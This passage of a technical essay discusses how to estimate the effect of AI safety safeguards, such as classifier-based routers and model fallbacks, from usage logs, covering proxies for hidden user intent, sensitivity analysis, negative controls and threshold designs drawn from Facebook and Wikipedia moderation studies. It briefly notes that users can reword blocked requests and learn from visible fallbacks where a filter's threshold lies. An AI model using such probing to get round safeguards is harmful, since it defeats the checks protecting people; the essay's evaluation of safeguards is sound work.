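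### Checks an analyst can run

The most useful check is whether the full text can predict harm that the representation misses. The analyst predicts outcomes from the representation, separately for treated and untreated requests, and then trains a second model to predict the errors from the full text. If the second model succeeds on held-out requests, the representation has lost information about harm. In the 99% example, the full text would identify the 855 untreated low-risk requests in the wrong group, which have a harm rate of 1% rather than 14.3%.

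This check focuses on the outcome, so a representation can pass even if it drops information that affects only treatment. A representation that fails may still be usable, since the lost information might predict harm without affecting treatment. The analyst can test whether that information also predicts treatment. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the log may have too few harmful responses to reveal a loss. The check also doesn't cover the kinds of request for which one of the two actions never occurred.

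Repeating the estimate with a representation that keeps more of the text takes little extra work and is often informative. If the estimate changes considerably while treated requests still have untreated counterparts, the smaller representation probably left out a confounder. But if the added text also pushes the propensity scores of treated requests towards 1, the change may only reflect a handful of untreated requests with very large weights.

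The analyst can also borrow the test that Veitch and colleagues used, which keeps the log's real requests and actions and simulates only the outcomes. The analyst sets the true effect of treatment in advance and could make the simulated harm rate also depend on a recorded category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and on the presence of common trigger words. Including the trigger words matters because the published tests of masking and residualization left out this kind of confounding. The confounder also needs some treated and untreated requests at every level, or the simulated problem will have no solution. If the method returns roughly the raw difference, as LEACE did, the representation has probably removed the confounder. If the method recovers the true effect, the representation can handle the kind of confounding the analyst simulated, though the real log may contain other kinds.

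## What can be done about features the log does not record?

The checks in the last section can detect when a representation loses part of a text, because the analyst can compare it with the full text, but they can't detect a feature that was never in the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, make the same distinction while studying how language models perform on data unlike their training data. Some omitted variables are outside the text, such as who wrote it. The others are in the text, where a human reader can see them, but not in the numbers a model computes from it.

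Features that the log records but the representation misses are easier to handle, because people can help find them. Keith and colleagues suggest having people judge the pairs of texts that an adjustment method treats as alike, and they warn against adjusting for all available text without human validation. For a safeguard, reviewers could read pairs of requests with similar representations and guess which one the router treated. If they do much better than chance, they have noticed something that the representation lacks, and the analyst can check whether it also affects harm.

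### Who can see the confounder

For features outside the text, it matters a great deal who is doing the analysis.

| Feature | Who could record it |
|---|---|
| Account trust signals and earlier flags | The provider |
| Membership of a programme for verified users | The provider and the member |
| The user's choice of model and fallback settings | The provider and the user |
| What the user intends to do with the answer | Nobody, except through hints |

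An outside analyst who has only the texts lacks Anthropic's account trust signals, so the safeguard may have received different inputs for two requests that look identical to the analyst.

The user's choice of model can also bias the estimate. Organizations that already used Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can use Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions, but the program doesn't cover Opus 5.5. Verified security teams therefore have a reason to choose Opus 5 for offensive work. If an analyst pools the two models' logs without recording which one each user chose, the treated and untreated requests may come from different kinds of customers.

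A user's intent, which even the provider can't record, biases the comparison only if it is connected to the safeguard's action in a way that the recorded features don't cover. Suppose a router applies a fixed rule to the text and a trust score. Intent is not a confounder if the log contains both, but it becomes one if the log omits the trust score, because hostile users tend to have lower scores and the router treats low-scoring users more often.

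A provider can therefore remove the hidden confounding without knowing what its users want, as long as it logs everything its safeguard used and any user settings that changed the action. But this can also remove overlap, as we saw with fixed rules.

### How intent can hide part of the effect

In the running example, 10% of the 8,000 treated high-risk requests ended in harm, compared with 20% of the 2,000 untreated ones. The difference of −10 percentage points is the router's effect on the treated high-risk requests only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Suppose 60% of the treated requests and 30% of the untreated ones came from users with hostile intent, and hostile intent raises the harm rate by 20 percentage points when the router does not act.

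The harm rate for untreated requests without hostile intent must then be 14%, because 14 + 0.3 × 20 = 20. Without the router, the treated group would have had a harm rate of 14 + 0.6 × 20 = 26%. The router reduced this to 10%, an effect of −16 points. Comparing the logged harm rates of 10% and 20% gives only −10 points, which understates the effect by more than a third because hostile intent was more common in the treated group.

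If the shares were reversed, perhaps because hostile users disguise their requests, the treated group's harm rate without the router would have been 14%, and the effect would have been −4 points. Across all 12,500 treated requests, the router would have prevented about 1,307 harmful responses in the first case and 347 in the second, but the analyst would estimate 827 in both.

### Using two proxies for one hidden confounder

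An analyst who can't record intent may have a proxy for it. Suppose a language model reads one of the user's old conversations and judges whether the user is hostile, and this judgment, W, is correct for 75% of hostile users and 75% of other users. Adjusting for W as if it were intent gives an effect of −11.3 points. This removes little of the bias, because most of the difference in intent remains among requests with the same W.

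Proximal causal inference can remove the rest by using a second proxy, Z. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, give four conditions, all of which apply among requests with the same recorded features:

1. W and Z are related to each other only through the hidden confounder.
2. W is unrelated to treatment once we know the confounder.
3. Z is unrelated to the outcome once we know the confounder and the treatment.
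4. Both proxies carry enough information about the confounder. A confounder with two values needs proxies with at least two values that genuinely help to predict it.

The method then looks for a bridge function, h, which converts W into a prediction of the outcome. It has to satisfy

E[Y | T = t, Z, X] = sum over w of h(t, w, X) × P(W = w | T = t, Z, X)

for every value of Z. The bridge function makes up for W's errors by exaggerating the difference between its values. Z makes it possible to find h, because it splits the requests into groups with different mixes of intent. Invented numbers for the high-risk requests show how this works.

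| High-risk requests | Share that W marks as hostile | Harm rate without the router |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, Z hostile (400) | 60% | 28% |
| Untreated, Z not hostile (1,600) | 35% | 18% |
| Treated (8,000) | 55% | Unknown |

Between the two untreated groups, the share that W marks as hostile differs by 25 points and the harm rate differs by 10. The bridge function must therefore be 10 / 0.25 = 40 points higher when W is "hostile", and the values that fit both rows are 44% for "hostile" and 4% for "not hostile". Applying these values to the treated group gives 0.55 × 44 + 0.45 × 4 = 26%, which is the correct rate. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect, −16 points, without knowing any user's intent or how often W is wrong.

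The 26% estimate is less precise than the plain 20% rate. With these numbers, its standard error is about 1.9 points, roughly twice as large. If Z barely changed the mix of intent, the method would divide one small difference by another, and the estimate could take almost any value.

### Getting both proxies from text

The main criticism of proximal methods is that suitable pairs of proxies are hard to find. Chen and colleagues propose making them from text written before the treatment. Their method uses two separate texts about each person and applies a different language model to each to predict the hidden confounder, without labelled examples. Using the same text for both predictions breaks the first condition, because an odd phrase can cause errors in both.

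They first tested this on simulated data in which a few numbers stood in for the texts. The true effect was 1.3.

| How the proxies were made | Estimated effect | 95% interval for the odds ratio between them |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two texts | 1.304 | 1.35 to 1.42 |
| Two models, two texts | 1.343 | 1.82 to 1.94 |
| One model, one text | 1.430 | Practically infinite |
| Two models, one text | 1.407 | 7.9 to 8.4 |

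The last column is the basis of a falsification check. The odds ratio measures how strongly the proxies are associated after adjusting for recorded features. If it is close to 1, at least one proxy probably contains no information about the confounder. If it is very high, the proxies probably share something besides the confounder. Chen and colleagues go ahead only if the whole interval lies between 1 and an upper limit that the analyst chooses, which they set to 2.

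The harder test used real intensive care notes, with a real diagnosis as the hidden confounder and simulated treatments and outcomes. Two language models, Flan-T5 and OLMo, each predicted from a different kind of note whether the patient had the diagnosis. Two of the settings passed the check, and both had low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true effect. Even a weak proxy can help. In the heart failure setting, which was one of the two, OLMo's predictions were right only 59% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 65% of the time.

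The method failed in some settings. When Flan-T5 read both kinds of note, its errors were correlated and the bias was higher. For high blood pressure, the two models' guesses were nearly useless, being right 49% and 52% of the time. In another setting, some patients had lung cancer, which was not among the recorded features and influenced both notes.

Passing the test is only moderately reassuring, because no test on the log can confirm the first three conditions without data on the hidden confounder. The upper limit is also somewhat arbitrary. The proxies in the invented example satisfy every condition, but their odds ratio among untreated requests is about 2.8, so a limit of 2 would reject them.

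Suitable texts are also harder to find in a safeguard's log. Chen and colleagues assume that the texts affect only the proxies, though they show that one of the two may also influence treatment. The current request is unsuitable because the classifier acts on it and the model answers it. Two old conversations from the same account are more promising, but Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, so an old conversation may influence both the safeguard and the answer. Even with memory off, both conversations reflect the user's occupation and style. A malware researcher might sound hostile in both, much as lung cancer appeared in both kinds of note.

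### Recovering the hidden feature with a neural network

Latent-variable models estimate the hidden confounder from everything in the log at once. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), for data with many noisy proxies. One neural network, the encoder, compresses each case's features, treatment and outcome into a few hidden numbers. Other networks, the decoder, are trained to reconstruct the features and the treatment from those numbers, and the outcome from those numbers and the treatment. The analyst treats the hidden numbers as the confounder and averages the predicted outcomes with and without treatment.

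Louizos and colleagues tested CEVAE on records of 11,984 pairs of American twins who each weighed under two kilograms at birth. The treatment was being the heavier twin, which lowered first-year mortality from 18.9% to 16.4%. They hid one twin from each pair in a way that depended on the length of the pregnancy, then replaced that length with three noisy copies. With little noise, CEVAE estimated the average effect slightly less accurately than ordinary methods. With a lot of noise, it did much better, and its error stayed low even when the copies were completely random. In that case, any information about the length of the pregnancy must have come from other columns, such as the mother's medical risk factors.

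Results were mixed on two standard benchmarks that didn't require proxies. In a study of job training, CEVAE's error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression. In a study of home visits to infants, its error was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for the best method.

Its effect estimates are guaranteed to be correct only if the model recovers the joint distribution of the hidden confounder and the recorded data. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that little theory shows when this kind of network recovers the true model. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) calls it unreasonable to believe that such a network can recover a hidden confounder from simple proxies.

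The running example shows that models can fit the data equally well and still imply different effects. One model of the high-risk group has hostile intent in 60% of treated requests and 30% of untreated ones, another reverses these shares, and a third has no hidden confounder. All three reproduce the 10% and 20% harm rates exactly, but they imply effects of −16, −4 and −10 points respectively. Text adds more data to fit, but something still has to link the hidden numbers to intent rather than to some other pattern. The four conditions provide that link in the two-proxy method, while in CEVAE it depends on the assumed structure and on how training happens to go.

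Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, found several ways CEVAE can fail. CEVAE assumes that the hidden numbers follow a bell curve. When the true confounder had only two values, its estimate did not converge to the correct effect as the data grew, although an exact method for two-valued variables did. A simple version of CEVAE with one more hidden dimension than it needed sometimes gave the wrong effect, even though it fit the data as well as a correct model.

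Their experiment with duplicated proxies is the most worrying for text. They added a copy of each proxy, which made accurate reconstruction of the proxies count for more in the network's training. The network's hidden numbers then stored the proxies themselves, and the estimate matched the one from ordinary adjustment for the proxies. Halving the weight on reconstruction restored the correct effect in this case, but lowering it further brought new errors, and at zero the estimate was the raw comparison. On data based on the infant study, no weight was consistently right. With images as proxies, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right answer, but 0.1 and 0.01 did not. An analyst with a real log doesn't know the true effect, so can't use it to tune this weight.

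The text of a request is redundant in topic, vocabulary and tone, so training a network to reconstruct it rewards encoding the text and ignoring intent. CEVAE also assumes that the recorded features don't directly affect the treatment or the outcome, but a safeguard's classifier acts on the text. I would trust a latent-variable estimate from a safeguard's log only if another method had already given a similar answer.

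### How strong would the confounder have to be?

When there are no good proxies, and no threshold or rule change that separates similar requests almost at random, the analyst can still do a sensitivity analysis. This means assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden confounder and calculating every effect compatible with that limit.

The marginal sensitivity model, proposed by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, limits how much the confounder can change the odds of treatment. Let e(X, U) be the propensity score given the hidden confounder U as well as the recorded features X. For a chosen number Λ of at least 1, the model assumes

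1/Λ ≤ [e(X, U)/(1 − e(X, U))] ÷ [e(X)/(1 − e(X))] ≤ Λ

If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the intent example, the router treated 4,800 hostile requests and missed 600, so the odds of treatment were 8 to 1. For the other high-risk requests, the odds were 3,200 to 1,400, or about 2.3 to 1. The recorded odds for the whole group were 4 to 1. Intent changes these odds by at most a factor of 2, so Λ = 2 allows for it.

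With Λ = 2, the untreated requests that ended in harm could represent twice as many treated requests as the log suggests, or half as many. Without the router, the treated group's harm rate could therefore have been anywhere from 10% to 40%, so the effect lies between −30 and 0 points. This range includes the example's true effect, −16. It only just reaches zero, so Λ = 2 is also the tipping point, and a confounder that changes the odds by less than a factor of two can't explain away the router's benefit.

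This calculation requires the true odds of treatment among untreated requests to average 4 to 1, because there are 8,000 treated requests and 2,000 untreated ones. Without this constraint, each request's odds could vary freely within the limits, and the range would be −40 to +4 points. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) applies similar constraints to logs with many features. Its interval is never wider than that of an earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, and it approaches the narrowest possible interval when the analyst can estimate the outcome's quantiles well. Harm is usually a yes-or-no outcome, and for such outcomes the paper only conjectures that a modified version would also approach the narrowest possible interval.

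Choosing Λ is difficult, as *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) points out, and the method also depends on a correct propensity model for the recorded features. If a safeguard's router exempts a few verified users and the log doesn't show who they are, no finite Λ is large enough, because those users' odds of treatment are zero. Only the no-assumption range of −90 to +10 points then remains, however few users are exempt.

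### Limits based on averages

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, avoid this problem by limiting the confounder's average influence rather than its largest. They compare the "short" analysis, which omits the hidden confounder, with the "long" one that would include it. For a regression with one constant treatment effect, they show that the size of the bias is

bias = ρ × √(R²_Y × R²_T/(1 − R²_T)) × S

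Here R²_T is the share of variation in treatment explained by the hidden confounder, out of what remains after accounting for the recorded features. R²_Y is the same share for the outcome, after accounting for treatment as well. The factor ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes in the two models, so it lies between −1 and 1. The analyst has to judge these three quantities. S is computed from the log as the square root of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained variance to the treatment's.

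S matters for safeguards because the recorded features predict so well when a safeguard is applied. If the outcome's unexplained variance is held fixed, S is ten times as large when those features explain 99% of the variation in treatment as when they explain none. A confounder that explains the same share of the remaining variation can therefore cause ten times as much bias. Adding the classifier's score to the log may remove one confounder, but it makes the estimate more sensitive to any that are left.

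Effects usually differ between requests, and *Long Story Short* extends the result to that case. Lin and colleagues adapt it to a problem that has the same form as the effect on the treated. They have labels for one set of texts and want to know a model's average error on another set without labels. Here, the labelled set is the untreated requests, and the analyst wants to know how often the treated ones would have ended in harm without the router. Their bound is

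bias ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The log determines σ, the typical error in predicting harm from recorded features, and ν, which measures how unevenly the analyst has to weight the untreated requests. C_Y describes how much the unrecorded confounder would improve the prediction of harm, and C_D describes how much it would change the weights.

For the high-risk group, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1. Intent explains about 5% of the variation in harm among untreated requests, which gives C_Y = 0.23. It also changes the weights enough to give C_D = 0.65. With ρ = 1, the product of these five values is 0.06, or 6 points, which matches the gap between −10 and −16.

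Suppose instead that the hidden confounder is an exemption that applies to 1% of the untreated requests. C_D is then about 0.1, so the bias is at most 4 points, even if the exemption explains all the variation in harm. The marginal sensitivity model gave a range of 100 points for the same confounder. This advantage disappears if a hidden feature makes the router always act, as a very low trust score might. The log then contains no untreated requests with that feature, and C_D has no upper limit.

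Analysts often choose plausible values of C_Y and C_D by comparing the hidden confounder with recorded ones. For example, they can leave the request's topic out of the analysis, calculate the C_Y and C_D that this omission would imply, and ask whether intent could be several times stronger. This comparison is a useful reference point, but the hidden confounder could be stronger than it suggests. A provider adds trust signals to a safeguard because it expects them to provide information that the text doesn't, so they could easily matter more than any recorded column. The provider can check this by running the analysis with and without the signals and publishing the difference.

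When some labels from the second set are available, Lin and colleagues also reverse the calculation, adjusting the assumed strength until the bound matches the observed error. For a safeguard, such labels could come from withholding treatment from a small random sample of the requests the router would have treated.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. If the analyst finds an effect anyway, something is wrong with the adjustment.

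Harm that occurred before the request can serve as a control for a safeguard's log. The analyst takes each account's conversations from the previous month, keeps those in which the safeguard never acted, and records whether any response was harmful. Today's block or reroute can't change last month's responses, so if accounts with treated requests had more harmful responses that month than accounts with similar untreated requests, the two groups probably differ in intent or some other lasting trait. Earlier harm also has the property that the two-proxy method requires of W, so it could serve as that proxy if the other conditions hold.

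Another control is a shadow run, in which the classifier scores live traffic but the provider doesn't act on the scores, perhaps in the weeks before launch. The analyst then analyzes the requests above the threshold as if they had been treated. Since they weren't, the adjusted difference in harm should be zero. In the intent example, it would be +6 points, because the harm rate is 26% among the requests that the router would have caught and 20% among the others. The test therefore measures the bias as well as detecting it. It is useful only if the shadow run applies account signals and exemptions exactly as the live router would, and if users behave as they will after launch. But hostile users may start disguising their requests only once the router begins to block them.

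A failed control doesn't always mean the main estimate is biased. Earlier harm could depend on something that doesn't influence harm today, such as a fault in the model a month ago that affected only certain customers. The analyst should find out what caused the failure before discarding the estimate.

A passed control is weaker evidence still, because the control can only detect confounders that affect its outcome. If someone with a clean record becomes angry today and asks for something dangerous, last month's harm would not reflect that. The control can also miss a confounder that does affect its outcome. Suppose that 3% of hostile users and 1% of other users had a harmful response last month. If intent is hostile in 60% of the 8,000 treated high-risk requests and 30% of the 2,000 untreated ones, the rates of harm last month would be 2.2% for the treated group and 1.6% for the untreated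 group. A standard test at the 5% level would miss this difference slightly more than half the time, even though the same confounder hides 6 points of the router's effect.

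## What can be learned at a filter's threshold, or when its rules change?

The methods so far try to correct for differences between requests. An analyst can instead compare requests of nearly equal risk that were treated differently. Such requests fall just on either side of a fixed rule's threshold. If a router sends every request that scores above 0.7 to a fallback model, requests scoring 0.699 and 0.701 go to different models, although the classifier rated them almost equally risky. Statisticians call a comparison across such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

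### Why one number is enough

The design assumes that harm changes gradually with the score, so it doesn't need overlap. The analyst also doesn't have to model the text, because everything the classifier reads affects the router's action only through the score. Two requests with scores near 0.7 can be about completely different things, as long as the mix of requests just above the threshold is nearly the same as the mix just below.

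The same goes for features that nobody recorded. Suppose the share of requests from hostile users rises steadily with the score, from 10% at 0.5 to 50% at 0.9. That share then differs by 20 percentage points between scores of 0.6 and 0.8, but by only 0.2 points between 0.699 and 0.701. Narrowing the comparison removes nearly all of this confounding without anyone having to measure intent.

Real safeguards rarely follow the score perfectly. Verified users may be exempt, and a conversation may already be on the weaker model when a low-scoring message arrives. The chance of treatment then jumps at the threshold c without going from 0 to 1. The fuzzy version of the design divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in treatment:

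effect at the threshold = (E[Y | S just above c] − E[Y | S just below c]) / (E[T | S just above c] − E[T | S just below c])

where S is the score. Suppose the router treats 10% of requests just below the threshold and 70% just above it, and the harm rate falls from 8% to 5%. Only 60% of requests changed treatment, so the effect on those requests must be −3/0.6 = −5 points. The estimate leaves out verified users and anyone else whose treatment would be the same on both sides.

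The formula assumes that harm would not jump at the threshold if the treatment didn't change there. Harm would jump anyway if users could steer their requests to just below 0.7, or if another rule used the same cutoff. The formula also assumes that crossing the threshold affects harm only through the treatment. OpenAI's second automated check, which delays some responses, could violate this if users give up during the delay. Finally, the formula assumes that no request would be treated below the threshold but untreated above it.

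No log has enough requests at exactly 0.7, so the analyst uses a window of scores around it. A wider window contains more requests but makes the two sides less alike. The usual compromise is to fit a straight line on each side, with more weight on scores near the threshold, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. Even then, the design needs a lot of data. In the example, comparing 1,000 requests on each side gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, and fitting lines makes it larger.

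### Deleted comments on Facebook

Automated moderation on social media has the same structure as a safety filter. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the fuzzy design to 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult American Facebook users wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not changed their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. Authors with a recent violation also could not post for a day.

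The design had to be fuzzy because user reports could get a comment below the threshold removed, and other systems could keep one above it from being removed. For each thread, and separately for each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold. They then counted later comments and later interventions (comments that Facebook hid or deleted). The table shows the effect of deletion in threads with at most 20 earlier comments, and its effect over the next seven days on users without a recent violation.

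| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Later interventions in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| The user's later comments and posts | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |
| Later interventions against the user | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |

In short threads, deleting a comment also reduced later interventions involving people other than its author by 0.88, so the deletion seems to have kept the conversation from getting worse. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

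Users soon went back to commenting but broke fewer rules. Over 28 days, the effect on the number of comments and posts was −2.0 (interval −10.1 to 6.1), while interventions were still down by 0.19. Among users with a recent violation, interventions fell by 0.28 over the same period, and changes in commenting were indistinguishable from zero.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on any outcome the researchers measured. Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing could be larger. A study of a safeguard that reroutes requests above one score and blocks them above a higher one would have the same limitation.

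The outcome measure is also weak, because Facebook's moderation systems both applied the treatment and detected later violations. A user who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same in this data as one who stopped making threats. Anyone who repeats the design on a language model should grade the responses with something other than the safeguard's own classifier.

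The researchers ran four checks. They inspected plots of the outcomes for visible jumps at the thresholds. They tested whether comments piled up on one side, as they would if commenters could steer their scores, and found no sign of it. As a negative control like those in the previous section, they repeated the analysis on comments from before the selected one, which moderation can't have affected, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. They also changed the width of the window slightly, which made little difference to the results.

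Steering is a more serious threat for language models, because rewording a blocked request and trying again takes seconds. Some requests just below the threshold would then be second attempts by people whose first attempt scored just above it. Following the Facebook study, an analyst can remove most of these by keeping only the first request near the threshold from each conversation or account. This doesn't remove requests from people who learned in earlier conversations what the filter lets through.

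A large log can't replace the nearly random assignment that a threshold provides. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared about 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found more compliance after removals by bots than after removals by human moderators. But bots and people may handle different posts and different users, and similar posts were not assigned to one or the other almost at random.

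### Warning marks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's RCFilters help volunteers find bad edits. A model called ORES estimates the probability that each edit is damaging, and a coloured mark appears beside edits that score above a threshold. The mark, which does not remove the edit, is the treatment, and the outcome is whether another editor reverts (undoes) the edit.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2019 to March 2020. They used edits with scores within 0.03 of the thresholds for three labels, "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" and "very likely damaging". The thresholds varied between editions and changed over time, so they used old models, configuration files and server records to find the threshold that applied to each edit, then measured each score as a distance from it. A provider that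 often retunes its classifier would have to do the same.

The marks made reverts more likely, especially for edits by established editors. Volunteers are often suspicious of anonymous users and newcomers, so the marks may have drawn their attention to damage by established editors they would otherwise have missed. Marked edits also had fewer reverts that a third editor later undid, which is a rough measure of unfair decisions.

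Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, analysed about four million edits in 17 Wikipedia editions and found that the effect of marking an edit depended on the threshold and the size of the community. At the highest threshold, marking an edit raised its chance of being reverted by about 3 percentage points overall and 3.6 points in large communities, with no detectable effect in small ones. At the lowest threshold, it raised the chance by about 2.4 points in small communities and had almost no effect in larger ones. They suggest that volunteers in large communities concentrate on the worst vandalism, while those in small communities try to catch everything.

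In small communities, edits with higher scores just below the lowest threshold were less likely to be reverted, the opposite of what a good classifier would produce. Wang and Zhu take this as a sign that ORES works less well in these communities. It could also make the estimated effect too large, because a fitted line that slopes down towards the threshold predicts a very low revert rate there, and any upward bend in the true curve would be counted as part of the jump.

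Wang and Zhu checked the design by looking for jumps in features that the mark couldn't have changed, such as the length of the edit and its number of external links, and found none. Vandals could have used ORES's public interface to test how an edit would score before making it. Wang and Zhu consider this unlikely because it takes a lot of effort, and other defences would probably catch the edit anyway. An attacker who wants dangerous help from a language model has much more to gain from this kind of testing. Even if the score is secret, the attacker can learn from every visible fallback which side of the threshold a request was on.

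### Clearly dangerous requests are far from the threshold

Both designs estimate effects only for cases near a threshold, and the Wikipedia results show that an effect at one threshold can be absent at another. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that hiding comments might have worked better at a different threshold.

As with trimming, the estimate therefore provides little information about clearly dangerous requests. The safeguard's effect on them could be larger if the stronger model often gave harmful answers to them, or smaller if the model's own training made it refuse them, leaving little harm to prevent. If only 500 of the running example's 12,500 treated requests scored close enough to the threshold to enter the comparison, the estimate would directly cover 4% of the requests that the router acted on.

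The fitted lines give a little information about the effect at scores above the threshold. Suppose a router follows its rule without exceptions and has an effect of −5 points at its threshold of 0.7. Around that score, harm rises by 3 points for every 0.1 of score among untreated requests and by 1 point among treated ones. The effect therefore grows by 2 points for every 0.1 of score, to about −6 at 0.75. A company deciding whether to raise its threshold to 0.75 could reasonably use this figure. Extending the same lines to 0.99 gives −10.8, but the log doesn't support that estimate because no untreated request scored near 0.99.

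A provider with different thresholds for different topics, models or types of account could estimate the effect at each threshold and see how much the effect varies.

### Rules with several inputs

Some safeguards act on more than one score. For example, a router might treat requests with a text score above 0.7 by sending them to a different model, but lower the threshold to 0.5 for accounts with a trust score below 0.3. Two requests with a text score of 0.6 would then go to different models if their accounts had trust scores of 0.29 and 0.31. The boundary between treated and untreated requests is a line with a step, and with more inputs it becomes a complicated surface.

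Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, developed a method that uses the whole boundary without having to find it. Let A(x) be the probability that the rule acts on a request with inputs x. The approximate propensity score is the average of this probability in a tiny neighbourhood of x:

approximate propensity score at x = limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of the average of A over all points within distance δ of x

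Under a fixed rule, the approximate score is 1 deep inside the treated region and 0 far outside it, like an ordinary propensity score, but on a straight part of the boundary it is 0.5. Narita and Yata prove that the log can identify an effect only where the approximate score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Rescale the inputs so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and choose a small distance δ.
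2. For each request, draw several hundred random points within δ of its inputs and run the rule on them. The share on which the rule acts is the request's approximate score.
3. Drop requests whose share is 0 or 1, because they are too far from the boundary.
4. Estimate how the rule's decision changes the outcome and how it changes treatment, adjusting for the approximate score both times, and divide the first by the second.

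The last step is a form of two-stage least squares and generalizes the ratio of jumps in the fuzzy design. Conventional standard errors are valid if δ is small enough. Adding inputs sharply reduces the number of requests that can be used by methods that look for close matches, but this method avoids that problem because it uses requests near every part of the boundary.

In one simulation, each of 10,000 cases had 100 inputs. A coin flip set the recommendation for about 1% of the cases, and a fixed rule built on a random forest set it for the rest. The true effect was 0.559. The table gives average results over 1,000 runs, with the root mean squared error as the typical error.

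| Cases used for the estimate | Number | Typical error | How often the 95% interval held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip cases only | 100 | 0.399 | Not reported |
| Within δ = 0.01 | 235 | 0.331 | 95.9% |
| Within δ = 0.1 | 1,274 | 0.173 | 95.0% |
| Within δ = 0.5 | 3,993 | 0.114 | 87.1% |
| Within δ = 1 | 5,561 | 0.163 | 37.4% |
| All cases, raw comparison | 10,000 | 0.634 | Not reported |

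Using cases near the boundary cut the error by more than half compared with using the coin flips alone. But the intervals became unreliable before the error started to rise, so an analyst who chose δ only for accuracy would be overconfident. Narita and Yata leave an automatic choice of δ to future work and recommend trying several values.

They also applied the method to a $10 billion relief fund for American hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals qualified if they served enough low-income patients, provided enough unpaid care and had a profit margin of at most 3%. A simple regression linked each extra million dollars to 5.58 more Covid patients in a hospital's beds, apparently because the money went to hospitals that had more Covid patients. Comparing hospitals near the eligibility boundary instead gave estimates of 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, which were not statistically significant.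 However, with δ = 0.05, only 429 of about 4,000 hospitals were close enough to the boundary to use.

For a language model, the method is better suited to a few scores than to the text itself. Its main theory assumes inputs that vary continuously, but text changes in discrete steps. Embedding coordinates vary continuously, but embeddings of text may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, so most random points near an embedding would correspond to no possible text. The classifier's action on those points would reveal little about real requests near the boundary.

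Even when a filter uses a single score, a model built from decision trees may produce so few distinct values that there are no requests just above or just below the threshold to compare. Narita and Yata solve this by using the continuous inputs behind the score, but a text classifier may have no such inputs. Safeguard operators should also follow their advice to store rules in a form that can be rerun, and to record the rule's recommendation even when a person overrides it.

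### When the classifier itself changes

A rule change can reveal a filter's effects on a wider range of requests than those near its threshold. When Fable 5 launched, almost all biology questions fell back to Opus 5. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the model's biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, created new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually stay with Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

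The announcement's 85% figure describes how often the safeguard acts, which is useful because most of the released requests were probably harmless. The announcement doesn't show how much harm the old fallbacks had prevented, or whether the update allowed some of that harm to return. The Facebook study shows that a company can estimate such effects from production logs, but it examined comments written by people.

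To estimate the effect from the update, Anthropic would first have to find the released requests, those that the old classifier would flag and the new one would pass. If it had only raised a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, these would be the requests with stored scores between the two. But retraining changed what the scores mean, so the company would have to run both classifiers on requests from before and after the update, with the same files and memory that the live classifier saw. Opus 5 answered the released requests before the update and Fable 5 answered them afterwards, so the difference in harm between the two periods is the effect of removing the fallback, if nothing else changed.

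The sample has to be large because harm is rare among requests like these. Suppose there are 10,000 released requests in the month before the update and 10,000 in the month after, and harmful responses rise from 20 to 30. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

Other changes may have happened in the same month, such as schools reopening, providers releasing other models, or graders changing their instructions. Biology requests that both classifiers pass can serve as a comparison group, because Fable 5 answered them in both periods. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the change among released requests gives a difference-in-differences estimate, which assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update.

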